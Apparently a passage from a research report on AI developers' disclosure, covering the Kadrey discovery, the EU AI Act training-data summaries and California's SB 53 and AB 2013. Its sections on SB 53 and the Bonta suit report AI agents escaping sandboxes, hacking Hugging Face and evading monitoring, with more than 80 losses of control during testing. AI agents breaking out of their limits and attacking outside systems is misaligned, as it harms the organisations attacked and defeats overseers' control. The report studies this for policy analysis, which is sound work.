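Lawsuits discourage voluntary disclosure, but they also force out facts that no company would have published. The *Kadrey* case has repeatedly brought out such facts. The 2023 complaint based its claims on Books3. It noted that shadow-library books were available through torrents, but did not allege that Meta had torrented anything. People who download a file by torrent usually also upload pieces of it to others. Discovery revealed that Meta had torrented shadow libraries, which became the basis of a further claim.

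The details were still emerging in October 2026. PayAuthors' *Meta's torrenting witness, now public* (2026) summarises testimony that a Meta engineer directly downloaded about 7 million LibGen files in 2023, that Meta had no policy on torrenting until 2025, and that it has no record of who approved the use of LibGen. Six days after excerpts of the testimony became public, a magistrate judge ordered Meta to name everyone who decided to download or torrent the shadow libraries. According to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026), Meta must also explain how it acquired nine terabytes of shadow-library data that it has since deleted.

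Meta has not handed everything over readily. Van der Sar reports in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* that Meta admitted in early 2025 to withholding relevant documents until after the deadline. Chhabria then allowed the authors more discovery, and in September 2026 the magistrate judge ordered Meta to produce a log of every command typed on the servers it used for torrenting. In a dispute over magazines, Meta identified only nine issues, published over 17 years, as training data. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that a judge said so low a number "seems rather fanciful to me".

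The public sees only part of this evidence. A protective order limits who may read what the parties exchange, and a party can ask the court to seal documents it files. In 2024 OpenAI let the Times's experts search its training data, but only on computers that OpenAI controlled and under strict confidentiality. In January 2026 a judge upheld an order requiring OpenAI to give the news publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. That may be the largest sample of chatbot use any outsider has received, but researchers can't see it. Both disclosures are private, so neither would count towards recovery in this forecast.

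Courts sometimes reject requests for secrecy. In January 2025 Judge Chhabria refused to seal much of a filing about Meta's use of LibGen. After reading the documents, he wrote that Meta's request had nothing to do with protecting business information from competitors and was "designed to avoid negative publicity". Companies that withhold information about training cite competition as their reason far more often than embarrassment.

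Discovery is also slow and uneven. It revealed Meta's use of LibGen about two years after the company released the first LLaMA. It covers only companies that have been sued, only the works in dispute, and mostly old models. Courts limit it to what a case needs. Publishers suing Meta asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had torrented books, hoping to show that a downloader can avoid uploading. The magistrate judge denied the request because the publishers' expert could test the software directly.

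Information revealed in one lawsuit can prompt another. In May 2026 the academic publisher Cognella made torrenting central to its lawsuit, *Cognella Inc v Meta Platforms* (2026). The plaintiffs in *HOBBS et al v PLATFORMS INC* (2026) also blamed Meta researchers and executives by name. Employees who could be named in a complaint have a reason to write less down, which would make later discovery less informative.

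### Bills that would let authors demand records

An author who suspects that a company trained a model on their book currently has to sue before getting any records, but needs some evidence to sue. Two bills would remove that obstacle. Senator Peter Welch introduced the federal TRAIN Act in 2024 and reintroduced it in July 2025. It would let a copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer used their work get a subpoena from a court clerk. The developer would then have to produce copies of the works or records that identify them. If it refused, courts would presume that it had copied the work unless it proved otherwise. The owner would have to keep the records confidential, so the public might learn nothing.

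California's AB 412 would require developers to document the copyrighted works they train on and to answer owners' questions about them. The bill stalled in 2025 and was before a state senate committee in June 2026. *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (Techdirt, 2026) reprints an article by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that opposes the bill. The EFF objects mainly that the records developers would need often do not exist. The US Copyright Office has no machine-readable list of registered works, some registrations include no public copy of the work, and a web page rarely states who owns what is on it. The EFF adds that large companies could afford to comply but small developers and hobbyists could not.

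The objection is strong against a duty to list every copyrighted work in advance, because a developer with trillions of tokens of web text can't know which paragraphs someone has registered. It is much weaker against a duty to answer a question about a particular work, because the owner supplies the text and proof of ownership and the developer only has to search. Shen and colleagues call this "membership access", a yes-or-no answer about whether a document is in the dataset. They note that it works best for long and distinctive texts. A novel is easier to find than a recipe or a news item that many sites have copied.

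Searching also requires the developer to have kept the data. Meta has deleted some of its pirated files, and in 2022 OpenAI deleted the two book collections used for GPT-3. A law could require developers to keep their training data from now on, but it couldn't restore deleted data. The TRAIN Act's presumption would at least prevent a company from benefiting from having no records, although it might also punish small developers who never had a reason to keep them.

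### How much of the secrecy comes from litigation

Wan and colleagues write that copyright litigation "disincentivizes transparency about training data", but that it can't explain why companies differ so much. On the Index's 12 indicators for how a company acquired its data, IBM scored 100%, AI21 Labs 92% and Writer 58%. Google and Meta scored 33%, Anthropic 25% and OpenAI 8%. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI scored 0%. All ten companies sell to American customers and could face American copyright claims.

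But the legal risk varies among companies under the same law. A company that avoided pirated books loses little by listing its sources, while one that downloaded millions of them could lose billions. IBM's advertising contrasts its Granite models with others "trained on pirated data". This fits the unravelling theory, which predicts that companies with good news will disclose it. IBM's openness is therefore compatible with an effect of litigation, and suggests that the threat of a lawsuit discourages disclosure roughly in proportion to what a company has to hide, though outsiders can't confirm that IBM's list is complete.

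Nvidia fits less well with the theory that lawsuits discourage disclosure. Authors sued it in March 2024 after it had named The Pile as a source of training data, yet in 2025 it published trillions of tokens of training data for its Nemotron models. However, Nvidia earns most of its money from chips and gains when other people train models, so it has less reason than OpenAI to guard its data.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI withhold training computation and parameter counts as firmly as they withhold data sources, even though the first two reveal nothing about whose work a company copied. OpenAI stopped publishing all three with GPT-4 in March 2023, three months before authors first sued it. Programmers had already sued over its coding model in November 2022, so lawyers may have had some influence, but litigation can't explain secrecy about the size of the model.

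Competition is probably the main reason labs keep their inputs secret, and litigation makes them more secretive about named sources, especially collections of books. Lawsuits can therefore change the forecast only to a limited extent. Among the four figures in the test for recovery, litigation has a strong effect on disclosure of the data mixture, a weak effect on disclosure of the amount of data, and almost no effect on disclosure of parameters or computation. Even if every lawsuit ended, a lab would still need a reason to publish a second figure.

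### What settlements, licences and rulings would change

Settlements like Anthropic's strengthen other companies' incentive to hide old downloads of pirated books. At about $3,100 per book, a company holding a million eligible pirated books could expect to pay some $3 billion if their owners found out. Settlements may encourage disclosure about new models, because a company that has switched to books it bought and scanned can say so at little risk under Alsup's ruling. Anthropic has not become noticeably more open since settling. Its June 2026 system card still describes the training data as a "proprietary mix", and authors and publishers who left the settlement are still suing. A private settlement would reveal even less than *Bartz* did, since nobody would need to publish a list of works.

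Licences remove the legal reason for hiding the licensed source, and companies often announce such deals, as OpenAI has with the Associated Press and News Corp, among others. But they seldom say which model used the material or how much of it. According to Wan and colleagues, IBM was the only company in the 2025 Index to name the licensed sources behind its flagship model. Publishers and labs both have reasons to keep prices confidential. Labs also have to consider that a working market for licences helps other copyright owners argue that unlicensed copying costs them money. A full list of licensed sources would also prompt questions about whatever was missing from it.

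Licences are unlikely to cover most training data. Meta tried to license books but gave up after finding it harder than expected, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. A lab that licenses work from a few large publishers and takes the rest from the open web could safely name those publishers. That would help readers a little, but it wouldn't help writers whose work came from the open web.

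A final ruling that training is fair use would do the most to make disclosure safe, especially if it applied regardless of how the company obtained the works. The rulings so far are narrower. In *Bartz* and *Kadrey*, the companies won on training but could still be liable for how they got the books, which a list of sources would reveal. A Supreme Court decision would also not change European law, privacy claims or websites' terms of use. Such a ruling would most likely lead companies to describe their lawful sources somewhat more fully, but their commercial reasons for secrecy would remain.

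A final ruling against fair use would make companies more secretive about existing models, but it could make them more open about later ones if they trained those on licensed material and wanted customers to know it. How long the secrecy about existing models lasted would depend partly on the three-year deadline for American copyright owners to sue, which most courts count from when the owner discovered the copying or should have discovered it. A company that names its sources starts the three-year period and risks lawsuits during it, but staying silent may leave it open to the same claims for much longer.

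## What Europe's training-data summaries have produced

The EU's AI Act requires companies to publish some of the information about training data that lawsuits discourage them from revealing. Under Article 53(1)(d), anyone who puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train it. The duty began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Most leading developers ignored the official form for most of that year, then published dozens of summaries around the time that fines became possible. A law can evidently make secretive companies publish summaries, but most of these summaries contain little that an author could act on.

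### What the form asks for

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, published the form nine days before the duty began. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes it as a six-page Word document in three parts. In the first, the developer identifies itself and the model and gives basic facts about each type of training data, such as text or images. The second covers the sources: public datasets, private datasets, pages the developer crawled, data from its users, synthetic data and any other sources. In the third, the developer explains how it respected limits on copying and removed illegal content.

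The most demanding question is about crawled websites. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, developers must list the top 10% of the domains they crawled, ranked by how much content they took from each. Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large developer that had crawled two million domains would therefore name 200,000 of them. The list would almost certainly include a national newspaper but probably not a novelist's personal website.

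Other questions on the form require less detail. If a developer got a private dataset from a third party without a commercial licence from the rightsholders, it has to name the dataset only if its use is already publicly known. The AI Office doesn't ask for a list of individual works because it considers this more than a summary requires. Open Future, a think tank that had drafted its own version of the form, objects in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the office settled for broad size ranges instead of the precise figures Open Future had proposed. Maynard's *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* notes that SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters, falls in the same top range for text as GPT-5.5.

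The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before the duty began. If they can't recover some of the information about an older model, for example because they deleted its training data, they may leave that information out but must explain why.

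### What only regulators and business customers receive

The other documentation that the AI Act requires for these models is private. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) explains that developers must keep technical documentation that the AI Office and national authorities can request, and must also give information to companies that build products on their models. An annex to the Act lists what regulators can ask for, including the model's architecture and parameter count, the size and origin of its training data, the computation used to train it and its energy use.

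A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these requirements into a standard form. Companies that sign its transparency chapter agree to complete the form, keep it up to date and retain it for ten years. The Code encourages them to consider publishing parts of the form but doesn't require them to.

The AI Office can therefore privately obtain three of the four figures in the test for input recovery: parameter count, amount of data and training computation. Customers should also receive the parameter count, although developers can withhold trade secrets from them. Developers of open-source models must publish a training-data summary, but they don't have to prepare private documentation for the AI Office or customers unless their models are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

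### Summaries arrived with the threat of fines

OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began. That December, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reported that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had each published only a short passage about the training data for their newest models, although all three had signed the Code. In January, Google and OpenAI told the news outlet Euractiv that they were working to understand the requirements, and Mistral did not reply, according to Blankvoort and colleagues. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that the Commission was willing to impose fines but was still assessing whether the duty already applied to the newer models.

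ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) reports that only four developers had published summaries by late March 2026, all for small or open-source models. In July, Maynard found summaries for 11 models from seven developers, which by then included Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had still published none. Maynard attributed such gaps mostly to the later deadline for older models, but that can't explain the missing summary for Anthropic's Fable 5, which came out in June 2026. A simpler explanation is that nobody could yet fine Anthropic for not publishing one.

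OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before enforcement began, although OpenAI had released the model the previous December. On 7 August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported summaries from Anthropic and Mistral as well. By 2 December, the lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries from 28 developers.

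Meta, xAI and Midjourney have all now published summaries, even though they had avoided voluntary disclosure. Meta refused to sign the Code in July 2025, xAI signed only the Code's chapter on safety and security, and Midjourney had earned no points for upstream disclosure in the 2025 Index. Their summaries are strong evidence that a legal duty backed by fines can get disclosure from companies that voluntary schemes do not reach.

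### How the auditors grade a summary

The AI Accountability Lab is a research group at Trinity College Dublin. Gahntz works at Mozilla, which funds the audit. The auditors divide the form into 242 small questions, mark each answer as sufficient (1 point), partly sufficient (half a point) or insufficient (0), and weight the marks by importance. The weighted averages produce two grades from A+ to F. The transparency grade depends on whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness grade depends on whether people can easily obtain the information and understand it well enough to act on it.

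One auditor scored the first five summaries and another checked the scores, and they recorded no disagreements. This is weaker evidence of reliability than the Index's agreement rate, because the Index's two scorers work independently. The auditors can't inspect training data, so a high grade doesn't show that a developer's answers are true.

A developer can score well on the form of its document while disclosing almost nothing about its data. Blankvoort and colleagues gave Microsoft's early document for Phi-4 87% for the transparency of the document itself, but 4% for its public datasets and 0% for crawled data. Microsoft answered one question about its data sources by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The document's overall grades were a D and an F. A simple dataset also helps a developer's grade. Bria, which makes image models,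 scored 100% in most sections, partly because it trains only on licensed data and so had few questions to answer.

The table shows the grades on 2 December 2026 for some of the 64 summaries that the auditors had assessed by then.

| Developer | Summaries graded | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias | 2 | A+ and A | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | A and B+ | A+ |
| Hugging Face | 1 | B+ | B+ |
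| Nvidia | 2 | B and C+ | C+ |
| Google | 2 | C+ | C |
| OpenAI | 6 | C+ | D+ |
| xAI | 2 | C+ and C | C |
| Mistral | 5 | C | C |
| Anthropic | 8 | One C+, otherwise C | D+ |
| Meta | 3 | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek | 1 | D+ | D+ |

The best grades went mostly to small European developers that publish their models openly. These developers have fewer commercial secrets to lose, and several chose their data so that they could describe it. DeepSeek's result shows that publishing weights is not enough for a good grade. The high grades show that a developer can complete the form well without a large legal department, so the leading labs can't plausibly use the effort involved as an excuse.

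The largest companies received very similar grades, and OpenAI received the same pair of grades for all six of its summaries, including the one for GPT-6 Astra. So far it seems to have settled on a level of detail and repeated it, though it has had only a few months to improve.

### Why the share of missing summaries is uncertain

In August the auditors had found 39 summaries and thought 20 were missing, so they had found 66% of the total. By December they had found 80 and thought 46 were missing, which put the share at 63%. The number found doubled because developers kept publishing summaries for new models and the auditors kept searching. The share did not rise, because the auditors also identified more models without a summary, including some from developers that had published summaries for other models.

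Google, OpenAI and Anthropic account for more than half of the missing summaries. The auditors found 2 summaries from Google and 14 Google models without one. They found 7 summaries from OpenAI, with 4 missing, and 9 from Anthropic, with 6 missing. Anthropic's six missing summaries are all for models older than Claude Opus 4.7, and every later Anthropic model on the tracker has one. Anthropic's record has therefore improved, although the overall share doesn't show it.

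Google's figures depend on how many models one summary can cover. The AI Accountability Lab notes that Google publishes summaries for broad families such as "Gemini Pro", even where the models differ considerably. If the AI Office accepted that practice, some of the 14 gaps might disappear. Similarly, OpenAI published a summary for the Luna version of GPT-5.6 but not for Sol, though the auditors concede that Sol might not need one if OpenAI built it from Luna. In its summary for Astra, OpenAI states that the figures apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", which could cover quite different models.

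Nobody has an official list of the models that need a summary. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and was trained with more than 10²³ operations, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. Outsiders can often only guess how many operations a developer used. A model with 2 billion parameters would reach the threshold only after training on about 8 trillion tokens. The list of models with missing summaries includes two of that size from the Italian company Almawave, but these models may not need summaries.

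Other errors probably make the share found too high. Gemini 4 and Claude Fable 5.2 appear on neither list, nor do any models from Alibaba or Moonshot AI. Microsoft published 20 of the 80 summaries, including at least 12 for models released before August 2025, which didn't need summaries until 2027. The auditors count these as found, but don't count other companies' older models as missing. Without the 12, the share found would be about 60%.

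Counting developers gives a better picture of compliance. Of the 32 developers on the tracker, 28 have published at least one summary. The other four include IBM and Writer, the two highest scorers in the 2025 Index, so a missing summary doesn't prove that a company is secretive about its data.

### What the companies leave out

The auditors' most serious finding, which the AI Accountability Lab reported in August, is that no developer had named the websites it crawled, even though the form explicitly asks for them. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* reported early uncertainty about the scope of the 10% rule. That uncertainty might explain why lists would differ in length, but it can't explain why developers provided none.

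Most developers said they used Common Crawl, which regularly releases new collections of web pages, but they didn't say which collections, so publishers don't know which ones to search for their own pages. Some companies, including Mistral, also didn't name their crawlers. Others used noncommittal language, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" certain measures to filter illegal content.

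Competition does not explain well why developers withhold the list of domains. In Open Future's view, the leading developers all train on nearly everything that is public, so their lists would be nearly identical and reveal no valuable secrets. If that is right, legal risk is a better explanation. The Law Society of Ireland warns in *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* that the required disclosures may expose developers to legal claims elsewhere.

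The auditors shared their findings with the four developers whose summaries they had assessed first, except Microsoft. Only the Swiss AI Initiative had replied by the time they wrote their paper. It accepted the problems they had identified in its summary for the Apertus models and said it would take them into account next time.

### The auditors' reading of the law

A low grade does not establish that a summary breaks the law, because the AI Office has published no standard for judging whether a summary is "sufficiently detailed" and the auditors had to write their own. They counted optional questions as mandatory to reward developers that volunteer more, so a company could answer everything the law requires and still lose points. They also interpreted a rule about where to publish the summary to mean that it should appear beside the model's other documents, and marked companies down for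 hiding it elsewhere.

Blankvoort and colleagues acknowledge that they had not yet tested their method with authors, regulators or other potential users of the summaries. This lack of testing matters most for the usefulness grade. The tracker also contains mistakes. For example, AI Accountability Lab's *GPT-5.5* (2026) gives the model's publication date as 7 August 2025, which is the release date of GPT-5.

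None of this affects the main complaint, because the form explicitly requires domains and crawler names. The exact grades are less certain, and a difference as small as that between a C and a C+ probably means little.

### What a complete form would still not show

Shen and colleagues argue that laws on training-data transparency rest on three fallacies. The first is assuming that the required information serves the law's purpose. The EU summary only describes a dataset, but an author who wants to know whether a developer used a particular novel needs a search of the data itself. Even a perfect summary would not answer that question unless it named a collection that contained the book.

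Companies may not report accurately just because a law requires it. According to the Law Society of Ireland, the AI Office will check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, but not whether it used specific content. Copyright owners must prove that themselves in national courts. Employees may be the best check on false answers, since they can see what the company collected. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a confidential tool through which people who work with model developers can report violations.

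The third is to assume that disclosure will change what companies do. The summaries are too recent to show whether it will, but their omissions make a large effect unlikely, because people can't object to the use of a website that no summary names. Open Future sees a more modest benefit in that a set of summaries could help the public understand how companies build AI and discuss who should share in the profits, even if a single summary doesn't help individuals enforce their rights.

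In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) doubts that more detail of the same kind would make companies accountable, and criticises California's training-data law on the same grounds. A list of sources doesn't show why a developer chose them, or what determined which pages its crawler collected first. Orr cites research suggesting that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites. This matters to researchers who study bias, but copyright owners would benefit from knowing that a developer used their work even if they never learned why.

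### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission first used its new powers in the last week of August 2026. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission had asked more than 30 companies how they complied with European copyright rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the recipients included developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The Commission sent separate questions about security to some developers of the most advanced models. It did not name the companies, but *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that they are based in the United States, Europe and Asia.

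These requests are a preliminary step before any formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). The AI Accountability Lab uses the word more loosely when it describes the AI Office as "currently investigating compliance". If a company doesn't answer, the Commission can send a further request and then fine it for failing to respond. The replies go to the Commission, so it may already know far more than the public about why summaries are missing.

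As of early December, the Commission had announced no formal proceedings or fines over a missing or inadequate summary. The better-known case against OpenAI and Anthropic is about AI agents that hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Four months is a short time for a European regulator, and the detailed rules for such proceedings took effect only on 10 August. But the leading labs didn't use the form until they faced the threat of fines, and they have little reason to add detail if that threat fades.

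Besides fining a developer, the Commission can require it to take corrective measures, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). An order to add the missing list of domains would help authors and publishers more than a fine would, and would show other developers how much detail the form requires.

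## American disclosure laws and their first tests

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's training-data form, so American labs' duties to publish come mainly from state laws. Two California laws have been in force since 1 January 2026. SB 53 covers severe risks, and AB 2013 covers training data. Neither requires companies to disclose a model's parameter count or training computation, two of the four figures in the test for input recovery.

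### What SB 53 makes public

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, about 300 times as many as GPT-3 used. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total. *Senate Bill No. 53* (LegiScan, 2025) imposes most duties only on "large frontier developers", which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

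A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model reaches one, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it manages models that only its own staff can use. The company itself chooses the thresholds and safeguards. If it changes the framework materially, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

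Every covered developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. The basic report gives facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that includes all this is enough, so the law made an existing practice of the leading labs mandatory and set a deadline for it. Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after releasing the model, which would now break the law if the model is above the computation threshold. Outsiders can't check whether it is, because Google doesn't publish how much computation it used.

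The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control. Most harms that ordinary users might suffer, such as those from bad medical advice, fall outside this definition.

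| Information | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public | Reviewed yearly, with changes out within 30 days |
| Transparency report | Public | At or before release |
| Critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days |
| Incidents that pose an imminent danger to life | A suitable authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours |
| Summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or on a schedule the company sets |

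Companies can redact the public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. These grounds include both reasons labs usually give for secrecy. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a company that redacts to keep the full version for five years and to describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it removed and why, so readers at least learn that something is missing.

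The public can't request the confidential reports, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public-records law. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on incidents, which it is expected to publish, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). The office will combine and anonymise the figures, so they won't meet the forecast's test for risk recovery, which requires a count from each lab.

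SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about a large developer's compliance with its own framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which apply only to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. That cap is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest of these developers, while the maximum fine under the EU's AI Act is at least 3%.

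### The Hugging Face attack and the definition of an incident

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the attack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Politico. OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily.

The law's definition of a critical safety incident explains the gap. Loss of control of a model and theft of its weights count only if they cause death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts, but the threshold is again 50 people or $1 billion. The remaining category requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. A company could dispute whether an incident meets nearly any of these conditions, and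 the company itself makes the first judgement.

In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. It proposed that developers monitor these models for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The proposal would have covered the Hugging Face attack, and would also have applied to OpenAI's competitors. Constantin notes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's.

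### The Midas Project's allegation

In February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project made the first public accusation under the law. It alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. This was the first model OpenAI had treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI released it without safeguards against misalignment, meaning protections in case the model deceived its developers or sabotaged their work. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring those safeguards for any model at that risk level.

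OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Indirect tests and its own experts' judgement suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied with SB 53. California's Department of Justice would not confirm or deny an investigation.

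The critics' case is plausible, since OpenAI explained its narrower reading only when it released the model, and it admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. Good faith would not be a complete defence, because SB 53 excuses reasonable statements made in good faith but not failure to follow a framework. OpenAI would have to persuade a court that its reading of the framework was correct.

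Outsiders could make this accusation only because OpenAI had published both the framework and its reasons for departing from the stricter reading, so in that respect the law worked. But a company's lawyers could conclude that precise promises are riskier than vague ones. The duty to publish and justify changes makes it awkward for a company to loosen its framework, but does nothing about one that was vague from the start.

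### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary of the whole complaint, lists no claim under SB 53.

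Bonta relies heavily on OpenAI's public statements that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, or sandboxes. He alleges that these assurances were misleading because OpenAI knew its safeguards might not contain the models, missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. He also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies.

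That last allegation resembles a breach of SB 53, but Bonta may have chosen other grounds because SB 53's text is more limited. It bans false statements only about catastrophic risk and a company's framework, whereas the Unfair Competition Law covers deceptive statements of any kind. SB 53 also provides only for fines, while Bonta wants an order that would make OpenAI change how it works, along with repayment of money and surrender of profits. The fines he seeks under the Unfair Competition Law are $2,500 per violation, so 400 violations would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53.

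According to Bonta, OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint includes this figure, which OpenAI had not featured prominently in its public documents. If few of those cases meet SB 53's definition of an incident, California's first yearly report could give the impression that little went wrong in 2026.

Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described some of the incidents only in general terms. He says it refused to give details of the full set of incidents. No court has tested these allegations yet. If they are true, a state with legal power to demand records had trouble getting more than the public already had, which weakens the idea that private disclosure reliably makes up for what companies withhold from the public.

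### Do such suits make companies publish less?

If a company's published assurances can be used as evidence against it, the company may publish fewer of them, qualify them, or make sure they are true. Research on shareholder lawsuits conflicts on which response to expect. Houston, Lin and colleagues (2019) found that companies issued more earnings forecasts when legal changes raised their risk of being sued and fewer when legal changes lowered it. The effect was mainly in forecasts of bad news. Bourveau, Lou and Wang (2018) found that companies disclosed more after American states made one type of shareholder suit harder to bring.

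The results are easier to reconcile if a lawsuit's effect depends on whether it targets what a company hid or what it said. A company has reason to announce bad news early if it fears being sued for hiding it, and to promise less if it fears being sued over its promises. AI companies now face both kinds of suit. California is suing OpenAI over its reassuring statements. Most of the other states suing OpenAI also say it deceived ChatGPT users by hiding incidents, according to Vinyas, and some want a court to order it to disclose them. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight of those states filed on 14 October. Four non-profits have since sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on the same statute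 as Bonta and seeks an injunction.

These laws will most likely lead to more incident reports and fewer broad promises. Labs would disclose more carefully but not much less, because SB 53 prevents large labs from dropping their risk summaries altogether. Copyright suits have hurt disclosure more, because releasing a list of pirated books can itself reveal the violation. A lab has less to gain from staying silent about a hacked company, since the victim may disclose the hack first.

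Voluntary detail about security carries more legal risk. A prosecutor could one day hold OpenAI to its published figure of 35 seconds for stopping a research job's output, so a cautious lawyer would prefer a vaguer word such as "promptly". So far, the suits and investigations haven't stopped OpenAI from publishing such figures.

### AB 2013's twelve topics

The Unfair Competition Law also matters for AB 2013, which has no penalty clause of its own. The law makes developers post documentation about training data on their websites before they offer a generative AI system to Californians. It covers systems released since 2022, whatever the developer's size, and Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111* shows that it applies even if the system is free. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, lists the topics:

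- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the data serves the system's purpose
- how many data points there are, in ranges if necessary
- what types of data points there are
- whether copyright, trademark or patent protects any of the data
- whether the developer bought or licensed it
- whether it includes personal information
- whether it includes aggregate consumer information
- how and why the developer cleaned or processed it
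- when the developer collected it, and whether collection continues
- when the developer first used it
- whether the developer used synthetic data

Most of these can be answered with a yes, a no or a date. The law exempts systems used only for security or for flying aircraft, and military systems available only to federal bodies.

Companies must cover the required topics in a "high-level summary", a term the law doesn't define. An earlier version of the bill required a description of each dataset. The law firm ECJ explains that legislators softened this partly because a developer's choice of datasets might itself be valuable to rivals. It asks whether a company could just list its sources without identifying who supplied each dataset. Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* likewise finds it unclear whether it would be enough to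 describe the data as a large body of internet text and images.

The same firm notes that the law names no enforcer and has no trade-secret exemption. According to an analysis for a state assembly committee, the law would probably be enforced through the Unfair Competition Law, under which a breach of another law can count as an unlawful business practice. Popular AI reports that California's Department of Justice has asked for money to enforce the law this way.

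OpenAI and xAI have both published very general documents. OpenAI groups the data for its various systems into broad sources, including public material, partnerships, users, human trainers and synthetic data, and says it began collecting data around 2018. xAI also names broad groups, such as public internet data and third-party material. An illustrator would probably learn nothing new from either document, since both show only that the company might have used pictures from the web.

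OpenAI discloses more on the European form, including size ranges and the name of its crawler. The company had much the same incentives in both places, so the difference probably comes from the questions, since tick-boxes are harder to answer vaguely than a request for a summary.

### xAI v. Bonta

xAI sued Bonta on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect, and then asked for a preliminary injunction, an order to stop enforcement against it while the case continued. It made three main arguments.

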